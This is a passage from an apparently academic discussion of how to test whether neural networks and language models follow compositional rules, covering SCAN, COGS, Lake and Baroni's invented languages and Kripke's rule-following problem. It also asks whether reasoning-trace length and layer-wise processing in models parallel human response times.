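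We can try to measure a model's expectations separately from its use of the rule. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) does this by giving models random strings of letters as if they were encoded messages. No shift turns a random string into sensible text, so the string is not evidence for any particular shift. If the model consistently chooses a shift of three, that tendency must come from its expectations. We could then check whether the same tendency explains its mistakes on real messages.

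Pavlick describes a similar attempt to separate the two with BERT, an early language model. She and her colleagues trained it from scratch on Wikipedia text altered to control how often certain verbs appeared. The model then had to choose between forms such as "run" and "runs" to match the subject of a sentence. It made more mistakes with rare verb forms and when the competing form was more common.

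A model that learned each noun and verb pair separately would show these effects of frequency, but it should do badly on pairs that had never appeared together in training. BERT made only slightly more mistakes on such pairs. This fits a model that classifies words as singular or plural and applies a general rule, but sometimes misclassifies rare words. Pavlick found that such misclassifications could explain some of the mistakes with rare verbs. When the competing form was much more common, BERT's mistakes seemed to come from a strong bias toward that form.

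## Tests of compositional generalisation and what they establish

In a test of compositional generalisation, the experimenter divides a set of examples so that certain parts never appear together in the training set, then tests the model on those combinations. Pavlick and her colleagues had similar control over BERT's training text, which they chose, so they knew that the model had never seen certain nouns and verbs together.

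### Holding out combinations

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in 2018, is a set of short commands that a model has to turn into actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version of the test, the training set contains many commands with words like "walk" and "run", but "jump" appears only by itself, paired with the action JUMP. The test set then contains commands like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". The meaning of "jump" and the effect of "twice" on "walk" are together enough to work out "jump twice".

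Lake and Baroni later trained a standard transformer on SCAN. It made no errors when the test commands were of the same kind as the training commands, but when it had seen "jump" only by itself during training, it got 99.27% of the test commands wrong. A perfect score on the easier test was therefore almost no evidence of whether the network could apply "twice" to a new verb.

In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, the model has to translate English sentences into logical forms, a notation that spells out who did what. For "A balloon was drawn by Emma", the logical form has three parts: balloon(1), draw.theme(3, 1) and draw.agent(3, Emma). The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, so 1 is the balloon and 3 is the act of drawing. The theme is what was drawn, and the agent is who drew it. COGS has 21 kinds of held-out combination. Most of them test a noun or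 verb in a role it never had in training, but three test new sentence structures.

### When the training data leave the rule open

Transformers trained only on COGS do very well on some of its generalisation tasks and get almost nothing right on others. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that this is partly due to the tasks themselves. In one task, names like "Paula" appear in training only by themselves, while other names appear as both subjects and objects. A transformer gets right 98% of the test sentences containing names like "Paula". In another task, phrases like "on the table" describe only objects in training, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". The test sentences use such phrases to describe subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned", and the transformer gets none of these sentences right.

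According to Jabbar and colleagues, the task with names requires only one real step, which is to work out that "Paula" is a name. The network can learn from the other names what a name does in a sentence. They tested this by changing the training data, using a revised version of COGS:

| Training data | Held-out name as subject | Held-out name as object |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92% | 81% |
| "Paula" has a logical form like a verb's | 3% | 19% |
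| No name ever appears as a subject | 22% | 40% |

The results fit their account quite well. The network failed when it had no sign that "Paula" was a name, and it did badly when it had never seen any name as a subject. The fall from 81% to 40% is harder to explain, since names still appeared as objects. However, removing sentences also left the network with less to learn from.

The task with phrases offers no such help, because the training data never includes a phrase describing a subject. The network might learn that these phrases can describe only objects, which is consistent with everything it was trained on. Real languages have restrictions of this sort. We can say "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but we say "the cat is asleep" and not "the asleep cat". When Jabbar and colleagues added sentences in which phrases beginning with "beside" described subjects, while phrases with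 "in" and "on" still described only objects, accuracy rose from 4% to 87%. The earlier failure is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the training data than of an inability to combine parts.

One could object that people generalise without this evidence. In 2024, Kim and Smolensky taught adults a small invented language in which adjectives described only objects. The adults still attached adjectives to subjects significantly more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues reply that these adults already spoke English, in which subjects can have descriptions. Their reply seems right, and it limits what either result can show. A network that fails the task lacks an expectation that adults have, wherever they got it, but the network may still be able to compute with separate parts.

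### What a pretrained model has already seen

Training on ordinary text can supply the missing evidence. Jabbar and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a 2019 language model, on the revised COGS sentences. It correctly handled 76% of the sentences in which a phrase describes the subject, while a transformer that hadn't been trained on ordinary text had got none right.

But Kim, Linzen and Smolensky warned in 2022 that pretraining may spoil the test by showing a model the uses of words that COGS holds out. T5 has presumably read many sentences with "Paula" as the subject, even though the COGS training set has none. Jabbar and colleagues think this does no harm as long as the model hasn't already learned to translate sentences into COGS's logical forms. T5 can't have learned that, because it came out a year before COGS.

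Whether this defence works depends on the claim. T5's score is good evidence that it can combine the English it had already learned with a new notation, but hardly any evidence that it can use a word in a position where that word never appeared in its training data. The defence is also weaker for today's models, since their training text may include SCAN and COGS themselves.

Lake and Baroni's invented languages from 2023 avoid most of this trouble because word meanings change from one lesson to the next.

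### A new language in every lesson

The program that generated Lake and Baroni's training languages gave each one four colour words and three words that operate on their neighbours. For each operating word, the program set whether it took one neighbour or two, whether a neighbour had to be a single colour word or could be a longer string, and how the results were arranged. In one language, "lug" takes a colour word A on its left and a string B on its right, and produces B A B A A. Each lesson had 14 examples and 10 new strings to translate. The network also had to reproduce the answers to the examples, which Lake and Baroni say was important for successful training.

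Lake and Baroni reserved the language with "zup" and "blicket" for testing and excluded from training any language that differed from it only in its words and colours.

Twenty-five people took the same test, in which they saw 14 examples and translated 10 new strings. Their answers were correct 80.7% of the time, or 72.5% when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. They often mistakenly turned each word into one circle, as if "fep" were a colour. A transformer trained in the usual way on just the 14 examples got no answers right in any of ten attempts.

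The best network trained on the invented languages scored perfectly when Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer each time. When they instead drew answers at random according to its probabilities, it scored 82.4%, or 77.8% on the longer answers, which is close to the human results. They also report that it could infer some operations that weren't in its training lessons. They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by showing that a standard network can achieve human-like systematicity.

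The similarity in overall accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained this network to imitate people, using typical human mistakes instead of the correct answers in 20% of cases. The strings people found hard also tended to be hard for the network, with a correlation of 0.79. This is more interesting, because the training did not include how hard people had found each string. But there were only ten strings, and almost any system would make more mistakes on the longer ones.

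They also applied the method to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of words like "jump" and "walk" between lessons. Errors on the "jump" commands fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the network failed every time on commands that needed longer outputs than it had practised, and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. So learning to use new words in familiar structures did not enable the network to handle new structures.

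### New strings for the same network

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the same kind of examples, generated 100 new strings, and tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the strings right under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

The network could translate "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which was in Lake and Baroni's own test, but it often failed when Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the first word and tried the equivalent of "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". Here "dax blicket zup" means red, yellow, red, and "zup fep" means three yellows. "Kiki" swaps them, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. The network got this right in 46% of 4,320 trials. In another 24%, it put all the yellows between two reds. That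 would be correct if "blicket" could take everything to its right as its neighbour, but the examples gave no support for this. Counting those answers as correct raises the score only to 70%, and no way of grouping the words produces the other answers.

Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a reply, but Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas by email that they try changing the order of the examples. Shuffling them raised the score to 64%, or 86% with the other reading. The suggestion was fair, since the examples were also shuffled in training and one fixed order might have been unlucky. But the order doesn't affect what the words mean, so a network that applied the rules reliably would not have improved.

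Accuracy also varied with the colour that appeared only by itself in the examples. With the examples in a fixed order, the network scored 62% when this colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples narrowed the gap, but yellow still had the lowest score, at 41%. The training lessons had paired words with colours at random, so yellow should not have been rarer or harder than the others. If the network applied "blicket" and "kiki" simply by moving whatever their neighbours stood for, it should have done as well with yellow as with green.

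A defender could say, as Pavlick might, that the operations are general but the network sometimes misidentifies the word for yellow. We could check this by testing the network on shorter strings containing the same word. If it made as many mistakes on those, the problem would be in recognising the word, but if it made none, the operations themselves would seem to depend on the colour.

### Rows of four, and rows of nine

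Goodale and Mascarenhas found that this network could not learn to repeat a circle once or nine times. They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One was trained on rules that produce rows shorter and longer than four, but not on rules that produce rows of four. It then could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times.

A network that had learned a general rule of repetition would have handled length four without practice. One that interpolated smoothly between three and five should have managed it too. The failure at four suggests that the network learned something closer to a separate procedure for each length. Surprisingly, another network that practised all lengths from two to eight equally often struggled to generalise at all, so the number of examples of each length can't fully explain these results.

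The failure at nine is harder to interpret because the network also failed to copy. When Goodale and Mascarenhas asked for the answer to one of the examples it had just been given, it couldn't reproduce the answer if the rule was outside the practised range. Lake and Baroni had never trained the network to produce more than eight circles, so it may have been unable to produce nine whether or not it had inferred the rule. This could also explain part of the decline between two and eight, because a string that repeats "zup" eight times and then adds a blue circle needs nine circles, even though eight repetitions are within the range.

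This explanation doesn't work for the failure at one, since the network could produce a single circle when asked for the meaning of a colour word.

### Competence and performance

Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that nobody tested people on the new strings, but they strongly suspect that people would not behave like the network. They are probably right about the colours and the rows of four, but people might also fail on some of the 25 strings that the network never got right, since they made mistakes on almost a fifth of Lake and Baroni's original items. The original experiment took people about 23 minutes on average, so it would be easy to test people on the new strings too.

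To test whether the network generalises as people do, we need the missing data on what people do with the same strings. Those data matter less for the claim that the network applies general operations to separate parts. Human mistakes on the same strings wouldn't defend that claim against the network's failures, because people and networks might fail for quite different reasons.

Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows about a language, from performance, how well she uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone may lose track of a sentence with clauses nested three deep even though she knows all the grammar it uses. If she can work it out with a pencil and enough time, the problem was her memory.

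If a limit on performance is hiding an ability, removing the limit should reveal it. A network that fails on rows of nine, for example, might succeed if it could write its answer in two parts. Anyone who appeals to competence should make a prediction like this, because otherwise we could excuse any failure by saying that the system really knew the rule.

Test designers often aim to measure competence. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, gives the example of SLOG, a 2023 benchmark that nests structures up to twelve levels deep. Ordinary language rarely goes beyond five levels, but SLOG's designers wanted to test knowledge of grammar without imitating human limits. Wei goes further and defines structural generalisation as getting every expression right, however deeply nested.

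Wei argues that, on this definition, a transformer cannot learn structural generalisation. The argument concerns nested logical statements such as "both true and it is not the case that false". Working out whether such statements are true at every depth belongs to a class of problems called NC¹. Earlier theorems show that everything a standard transformer can learn to do at every length is in a class called TC⁰, even if it writes out intermediate steps. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a transformer will fail on some sufficiently long statements, just as a person would fail at some depth. The argument doesn't show how long the statements have to be, and a transformer could still combine separate parts perfectly well at depth three.

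Wei also points out that a program with the rules written into it would pass any of these tests without learning anything. On SLOG, systems with some built-in knowledge of grammar scored 70.8%, while transformers scored 40.6%. This is an unfair comparison of how well the systems learn rules, but if we only want to know whether a system computes with parts, it doesn't matter whether the rules came from training or from a programmer.

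### Kripke's problem

Before Goodale and Mascarenhas tested rows of nine circles, every result with two to eight circles fitted two descriptions of the network. It might have learned to repeat a circle any number of times, or to repeat it two to eight times and do something else otherwise. Testing nine separated these descriptions, but if the network had succeeded, the results would also have fitted "repeat up to nine times", and any further success would have left a similar alternative with a higher limit.

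The philosopher Saul Kripke presented a version of this problem in 1982. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic asks how you know that you have always meant addition by "plus". Perhaps you meant "quus", which fits all your past answers because it gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise.

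The sceptic wants to know what makes 125 the right answer, given what you meant before, and being certain that you will say 125 doesn't settle that. Saying that you were disposed to answer 125 doesn't settle it either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and we don't count those as part of what they mean. Kripke's own answer was that a speaker belongs to a community that corrects her.

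The network raises the same question. We call its behaviour at nine a failure because Goodale and Mascarenhas decided that the rule was "repeat nine times". Nothing in the network's record shows that it should have given that answer. But this problem applies equally to people, so it can't be a reason to say that people follow rules and networks don't. In practice, a tester should state the rule beforehand and look for cases where likely alternative rules give different answers.

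Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, built tests around this problem. In one, a model reads that Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It has to write a general formula for her income, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485. Barman and colleagues also asked the models to solve the second problem directly.

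There were 214 such pairs. Two versions of the Qwen3 model, with 32 billion and 8 billion weights, scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the problems directly. When they had to apply their own formulas, the larger one scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%. So the models differed in how well they could state a rule and use it again, which their similar scores on direct solving didn't show.

In the version with the most extreme numbers, the larger model's score fell to 43.5%. It had written 191 correct formulas and applied 181 of them correctly to the original numbers, but only 90 to the new ones. The formulas were the same, so it most likely made arithmetic mistakes. Such mistakes are failures to carry out a rule accurately, and they don't show that the model had failed to find the rule.

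Another test gave the models a written procedure for adding two numbers one digit at a time, and asked them to write out every step. The larger Qwen3 model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the steps were right in only 24 of those. The other 66 correct answers can't be evidence that it followed the procedure. The model may have added the numbers in some other way and made mistakes in writing out the steps. In the terms used earlier, the sums were evidence of weak equivalence at best. When the numbers had 35 digits, the model got 39% of the sums right.

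Barman and colleagues also trained smaller models on addition. One learned to add numbers of up to 20 digits with 76% accuracy, but got nothing right at 21 or 22 digits. When they then trained it with information about which column each digit belonged to, its accuracy rose to 92% at up to 20 digits, 73% at 21 or 22, and 34% at 23 or 24. This information did not include how to carry. So a model that suddenly fails beyond its training range may still have a procedure for addition but be unable to line up the digits.

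The argument behind these tests also applies to them. They are finite, so they can't prove that a model has a rule, but they are better at showing which step fails. The ten models were open ones with at most 70 billion weights. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but higher scores still wouldn't settle what a finite number of correct answers shows.

### Reading the errors

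*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) examined another version of Lake and Baroni's network and distinguished systematic errors from unsystematic ones. A system makes a systematic error when it consistently applies a wrong assumption.

In one lesson, the word for "twice" appeared in only one example, where a colour word followed by the words for "thrice" and "twice" produced six circles. Other examples showed that the word for "thrice" tripled a circle, so the last word had to double the result. The network often treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". This is evidence against the network's ability to infer a word's meaning, but not necessarily against structured computation. A system with separate states for words and a general operation for repetition could still store the wrong number for one word.

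In other cases the network followed an unintended but consistent grouping of the words on some strings, then departed from it on very similar ones. These cases are more damaging because no single wrong assumption explains the answers. But Woydt and colleagues seem to have used the version that Lake and Baroni had trained to make some human mistakes, so we should expect some odd answers. Even so, the network's scores of 41%, 52% and 54% on its three worst lessons are much lower than that training would lead us to expect.

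They also found that 179 of the 200 lessons that Lake and Baroni set aside to monitor training used a set of three operations that had appeared together in the training lessons, with different words and colours. A model could therefore score well on those lessons by remembering familiar sets of operations. This objection doesn't apply to the language that people were tested on, because Lake and Baroni excluded it from training more strictly.

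If changing the training distribution changes a network's errors, this is evidence that the errors come from that distribution. Adding phrases with "beside" fixed most of the failures on subjects, and leaving out rows of four caused a new failure at four. But an error can come from the training data and also show that the network lacks a general rule. If the network had learned to repeat a circle any number of times, leaving out one number would have done little harm. In contrast, a few sentences with "beside" were enough for the network to extend a pattern to "in" and "on", which suggests that it already treated these words as one class.

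The clearest sign that a network lacks a rule is an error that depends on something the rule ignores and the training data balanced. The best example is an error that depends on the colour yellow, provided that the network can read the word for yellow in simpler strings. An error that depends on the order of the examples is another. Errors that merely become more common as strings get longer are much weaker evidence, because a system that uses the right rule can still make occasional mistakes in applying it. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete five steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 35 steps only about half the time.

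## Processing cost as evidence, and how it can be mimicked

Even a system that makes no errors usually takes longer on some problems than on others. Psychologists have used such differences as evidence since the nineteenth century. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* describes how the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders gave people a mild shock to the foot and timed how quickly they pressed a key. People took longer when the shock could come to either foot and each foot had its own key. Donders subtracted the shorter time from the longer one and took the difference to be the time needed to decide.

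The subtraction is valid only if adding a decision leaves everything else unchanged. Someone who has to choose between keys might also move her finger more cautiously, and then the difference would include the slower movement too. In the 1960s, Saul Sternberg avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and varying only the amount of work in it.

### Searching a remembered list

Sternberg's participants memorised a list of one to six digits, saw a test digit, and pressed a key to show whether it had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. The natural explanation is that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones one at a time, taking about 38 milliseconds for each. Everything else, such as seeing the test digit and pressing the key, took about 400 milliseconds regardless of the list's length.

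The times are also evidence about when the search ends. If people stop as soon as they find a match, they make four comparisons when the digit isn't on a list of four, but only two and a half on average when it is. The line for "yes" answers should then rise half as steeply as the line for "no" answers. Sternberg found that the two lines were about equally steep, and concluded that people go through the whole list even after finding a match. This could be efficient if pausing to check for a match takes longer than making another comparison.

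Psychologists have used similar reasoning to study vision. People find a red object among green ones equally fast no matter how many green ones there are. But they take longer to find a red circle among red squares and green circles as the number of objects grows. Anne Treisman concluded that in the second search, attention has to move from one object to the next.

### A parallel search with the same times

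In the early 1970s, the psychologist James Townsend showed that a system that processes all items at once can produce exactly the same response times as one that processes them one at a time.

Suppose a serial process finishes items at a rate of v = 25 per second, so each takes 40 milliseconds on average. In each millisecond, the current item has a 2.5% chance of being finished, however long the process has already spent on it. Four items take 160 milliseconds on average.

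Now suppose a parallel process starts on all four items together but has to divide its effort between them. While k items are unfinished, each gets a rate of v/k. With four unfinished items, each has a rate of 6.25 per second, or a 0.625% chance of being finished in the next millisecond. The chance that one of the four will be finished is therefore 2.5%, just as in the serial process. The other three then share the effort, at 8.33 per second each, and the chance that one of them will be finished in the next millisecond is again 2.5%. The next completion always comes at the rate

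k × v/k = v.

So the two processes have the same average times and the same variation in those times. If the serial process takes the items in random order, the probabilities of which item comes next are also the same. Both processes will therefore produce equally steep lines for "yes" and "no" answers if they always finish the list, and a shallower line for "yes" answers if they stop at a match.

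A straight line does still rule out some parallel processes. If every item kept the full rate of 25 per second however many others there were, the average times would level off:

| Items | One at a time | All at once, sharing effort | All at once, each at full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 120 ms | 73 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |

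Sternberg's finding that response time rises linearly with the number of items is good evidence that more items mean more work for some limited resource, but much weaker evidence that people handle the items one at a time.

Experiments that vary more than the number of items can better distinguish serial from parallel processing. Townsend and Nozawa's 1995 design makes each of two items easy or hard separately. Suppose an easy item takes 40 milliseconds and a hard one 80, and the participant has to finish both. A serial process takes 80 milliseconds if both items are easy, 120 if one is hard and 160 if both are. A parallel process that handles each item at its own pace takes 40, 80 and 80, so making the second item hard as well adds no time. But a parallel process that divides a fixed capacity between the items takes 80, 120 and 160 on average, because the total amount of work is the same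 as in the serial process.

To distinguish a serial process from Townsend's parallel one, we need to know when the first item is finished. Suppose one item is easy and the other hard, and participants name whichever they identify first. Leaving aside the time needed to speak, if they work serially in random order, the first answer should take 40 milliseconds on average when it is the easy item and 80 when it is the hard one. If they work on both items at once, sharing their effort in Townsend's way, it should take about 53 milliseconds whichever item it is. A difference between the times for the easy and hard items would count against the parallel process. Equal times would be less conclusive, since a serial process might happen to take 53 milliseconds on either item.

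### Changing the representation and the process together

In 1978, during the dispute about mental images, John Anderson argued that a much more general kind of mimicry is possible. He pointed out that a theory of representation predicts no behaviour until we add a process that uses the representation. We can therefore replace the representation with any other that keeps all the same distinctions, and change the process so that the predicted behaviour stays the same. The new process can translate the new representation into the old one, do what the old process did, and translate the result back. Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists could not establish whether mental images are like pictures or like descriptions.

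For example, one machine might store numbers as digits and another as prime factors, so that 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 and 18 is 2 × 3 × 3. To add these, the second machine multiplies out the factors, adds 12 and 18 to get 30, and stores the result as 2 × 3 × 5. Its sums will always match the first machine's, so we could not tell from any list of sums which machine was which.

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn both replied to Anderson in 1979. They pointed out that translation preserves the answers but need not preserve the amount of computation needed to reach them. The first machine can add two 300-digit numbers in about 300 small steps. The second has to factorise the result, and nobody knows a method that could do this for most numbers of that size in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Multiplication is easier for the second machine than for the first, because it only has to combine the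 two lists of factors. So the pattern of easy and hard problems would reveal the representation, even though the answers wouldn't. Pylyshyn also objected that Anderson had established only weak equivalence, whereas a theory of the mind aims at strong equivalence.

A defender of Anderson can say that we don't know how fast the mind's basic operations are, so the translation might take almost no time. This is hard to refute for small numbers, but the assumption becomes less plausible as the numbers grow, and its only support is that it saves the theory. The defender could also add a delay to the easy multiplications, which would make the second machine similar to M3.

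These replies don't work against Townsend's parallel process, which contains no serial search, needs no translation, and matches the serial process in both answers and processing cost. Processing cost is therefore better evidence against elaborate imitations than against some very simple alternatives.

### What counts as cost in a language model

Every forward pass in a language model goes through the same layers, whether the next token is obvious or very hard to predict. The time it takes depends largely on the hardware and how busy it is. Researchers have therefore measured how much work a problem takes by either the number of tokens the model writes before answering or the layer at which its answer settles.

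In Sternberg's task, a model that answers straight away can combine information from the new digit and every digit on the list in a single layer, so a list of six may need no more layers than a list of two. A model that first writes out a comparison for each digit will produce a fixed number of extra tokens per digit, so the number of tokens will rise in a straight line with the length of the list. That line correctly describes the written procedure, but the model might have been able to give the right answer before it wrote the first comparison.

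### Reasoning length and human response times

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of this kind. Reasoning models write a long passage of working, called a trace, before they answer. De Varda and colleagues compared the length of these traces with the time people took on the same problems. The seven tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms, intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

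*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main results for the model DeepSeek-R1. Trace length correlated with human response time at an average of 0.57 within a task and at 0.97 across tasks. MIT News reports that arithmetic problems required the least processing from both people and models, and ARC problems the most.

The first figure, a correlation of 0.57, is more informative. It means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human times between problems of the same kind. The second figure is more striking, but it rests on only seven averages, and almost any competent solver would spend less effort on a sum than on an ARC puzzle.

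Some of the match between human response times and the length of models' reasoning traces could come from reading, since a longer problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controls for problem length in a task where people and models choose the better explanation of some facts. Problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response times. GPT-OSS-120B's trace length was still clearly related to human times after this control, so reading can't explain all of the match.

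Hu and Wang also summarise the objections that followed in the journal. Dujmović argued that a similar profile of behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, since a bird and a car both take longer over a longer journey but move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues accepted that their result doesn't show a shared algorithm, and claim only that people and models both do more processing when a problem requires it. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar relation in dilemmas about moderating online content and gives the same warning about algorithms.

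### Where the match could come from

If each token in a trace is a step that the model needs, the length of the trace is an incidental effect, like M2's response times. Harder problems need more steps for both models and people, which would explain the match.

But the length of the working could also come from an expectation about how long it should be. A model might reach its answer after 50 tokens and keep checking it until it has written 400, because similar-looking problems usually get long solutions. It would then resemble M3, whose delays depend on an estimate of how long the answer should take.

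A model can acquire such expectations in two ways. The first is by learning from human text. People write longer solutions to problems they find harder, and they say which problems are hard. A model that learns to predict this text therefore learns something about which problems people find hard, even though the text contains no response times. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* shows how much a model can learn from human data. It describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and uses the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to estimate nearly four million human response times. Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in those times, compared with 75% for the original Llama. Part of both figures is due to the statistical method, which also allowed for differences between groups in the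 data, so the gap between them matters more than their size. Centaur itself takes no longer on the items that people answer slowly, but an engineer could add a timer to it to make an M3 that imitates people.

The second way is training on the traces themselves. Developers reward reasoning models for right answers, which favours longer traces where extra length helps, but they can also reward a particular length. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes researchers who trained models to have additive thinking times, so that two separate problems posed together should take as long as the two posed apart. Donders and Sternberg took additive times as a sign of separate steps, but such times are weaker evidence in a model trained to produce them. The model might have learned to do one problem and then the other, or it might have learned only how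 much to write.

Copying doesn't seem to be enough to produce the match. Hu and Wang report an earlier experiment by Hu and others on models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces. These models still wrote long traces, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34. This counts against the idea that any model that has learned the style of careful reasoning will match people. It is less clear what it implies about learning from human text, since these models were copying another model.

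### Tests of the match

One test is to make a model write less. If the tokens are necessary steps, accuracy should fall most on the problems with the longest traces, but if many of them are padding, it should fall only a little.

Hu and Wang varied the effort setting of two GPT-OSS models between low, medium and high. The match with human times hardly changed, with averages of 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 on a transformed scale of correlation. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But the setting also barely changed the length of the traces, and on arithmetic it made almost no difference to length. Hu and Wang had said that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting failed to alter the length, so by their own standard the result is little evidence of where the match comes from.

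Other researchers have cut the traces more successfully. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 much less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often introduce another round of checking. The traces became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a model skipped the trace and wrote only its solution. On MiniF2F, a set of mathematical proofs, it solved 36.4% of the problems, against 34.8% with full traces, and used about a quarter as many tokens. However, it had several attempts at each problem without the trace and only one with it, so the trace may still have improved its accuracy on a single attempt.

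These results suggest that much of a trace can be padding, but not that all of it is. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that o3-mini wrote most on the questions that models tended to get wrong when they had to answer without written reasoning. The rank correlation between trace length and accuracy without reasoning was about −0.7. Longer traces therefore go with problems that need more computation than a single forward pass provides. But a model that estimated difficulty accurately and padded its trace to match would show the same correlation.

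Telling the model how hard problems are supposed to be might separate the effect of expected difficulty on trace length from the effect of the computation required. We could take two sets of problems that need the same number of steps and tell the model that people find one set trivial and the other extremely hard. If the traces became longer on the supposedly hard set, and the extra tokens did not improve accuracy, trace length would depend partly on expected difficulty. If the traces stayed the same length, we would have to check that our claim had changed the difficulty the model expected before ruling out such an effect.

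Hu and Wang compared pairs of arithmetic conditions in which one should be harder, such as sums with and without carrying, or with three numbers and two. The models wrote more in the harder condition in 47 of 48 comparisons, though this is weaker evidence than the count suggests because the same items appear under three settings that hardly differed. Carrying also slowed people down significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed a similar pattern. Hu and Wang think a general habit of writing more on harder problems would not produce such a fine-grained match. That seems right, but a model that writes out each carry would produce much of the match without any knowledge of human response times. The results therefore suggest that the extra text reflects real steps rather than crude padding, but they don't show that people take the same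 steps.

#### Tasks without a human record

If a model's traces match human times because it has learned from human writing, the match should disappear on tasks that nobody has written about. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used made-up Italian words. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers judged whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In another, they saw a made-up word and chose between two real ones. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, did the same tasks under two prompts.

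Of the resulting eight correlations between trace length and human response time, only one, at 0.28, was statistically reliable, so the match had mostly disappeared. With eight tests, at least one such result would turn up by chance about a third of the time.

We should expect this result if the match depends on human records, but also if it depends on written steps, because nobody can work out step by step what "mavinchi" sounds like. Also, neither reasoning model agreed with people's choices reliably more often than chance in the first experiment, so there is little reason to think that the same items were hard for the models and for people.

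A fairer test would need a new task that does have steps, such as translating an invented language like Lake and Baroni's. An experimenter could vary the number of operations in each string, time people as they translate, and count the tokens in a model's traces. The training data might include texts about such languages in general, but not records of how long people take to translate a particular string in a newly invented one. If trace lengths still followed human times among strings of equal length, imitation of human records would be a poor explanation. The steps themselves would be a better one, though people and models might still take different steps.

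#### Successful and failed attempts

A match across problems can also hide differences in what happens on each problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data released by de Varda and colleagues. Five reasoning models tended to write more on the ARC puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a separate trace, showed no such relation.

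Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failures. The models had longer traces when they failed. People seem to give up early on some puzzles, but not all. The quickest quarter of their failed attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter a median of 79.

Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models on the same puzzle. A weak model that writes at length and fails would therefore contribute to the result. The results were less clear on a relational reasoning task, partly because each model made only five to eight errors. Still, the models don't stop where people do on ARC puzzles, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have learned to imitate the timing of human thought in any detail. They may have learned roughly which puzzles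 are hard, or may simply need more steps for them.

### The layer at which an answer settles

When a model answers without writing anything first, there is no trace length to measure. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked instead at how the answer develops from layer to layer. Normally a model converts only its last layer's output into next-token probabilities. They applied the same conversion to every earlier layer, a method called the logit lens, to see which answer the model would have given if it had stopped there.

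For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much better known. On questions about capitals like this one, the middle layers of OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, favoured the better-known city, and the later layers favoured the capital. The oldest and smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong city throughout its layers, while the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the right one.

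The study covered 18 language models and two vision models in six kinds of task. The layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end was later on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish, than on questions without one. A second measure, how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer before switching to the correct one, was also higher on the tempting questions for capitals and animals, but not for syllogisms or for sentences about people in jobs that are unusual for their gender.

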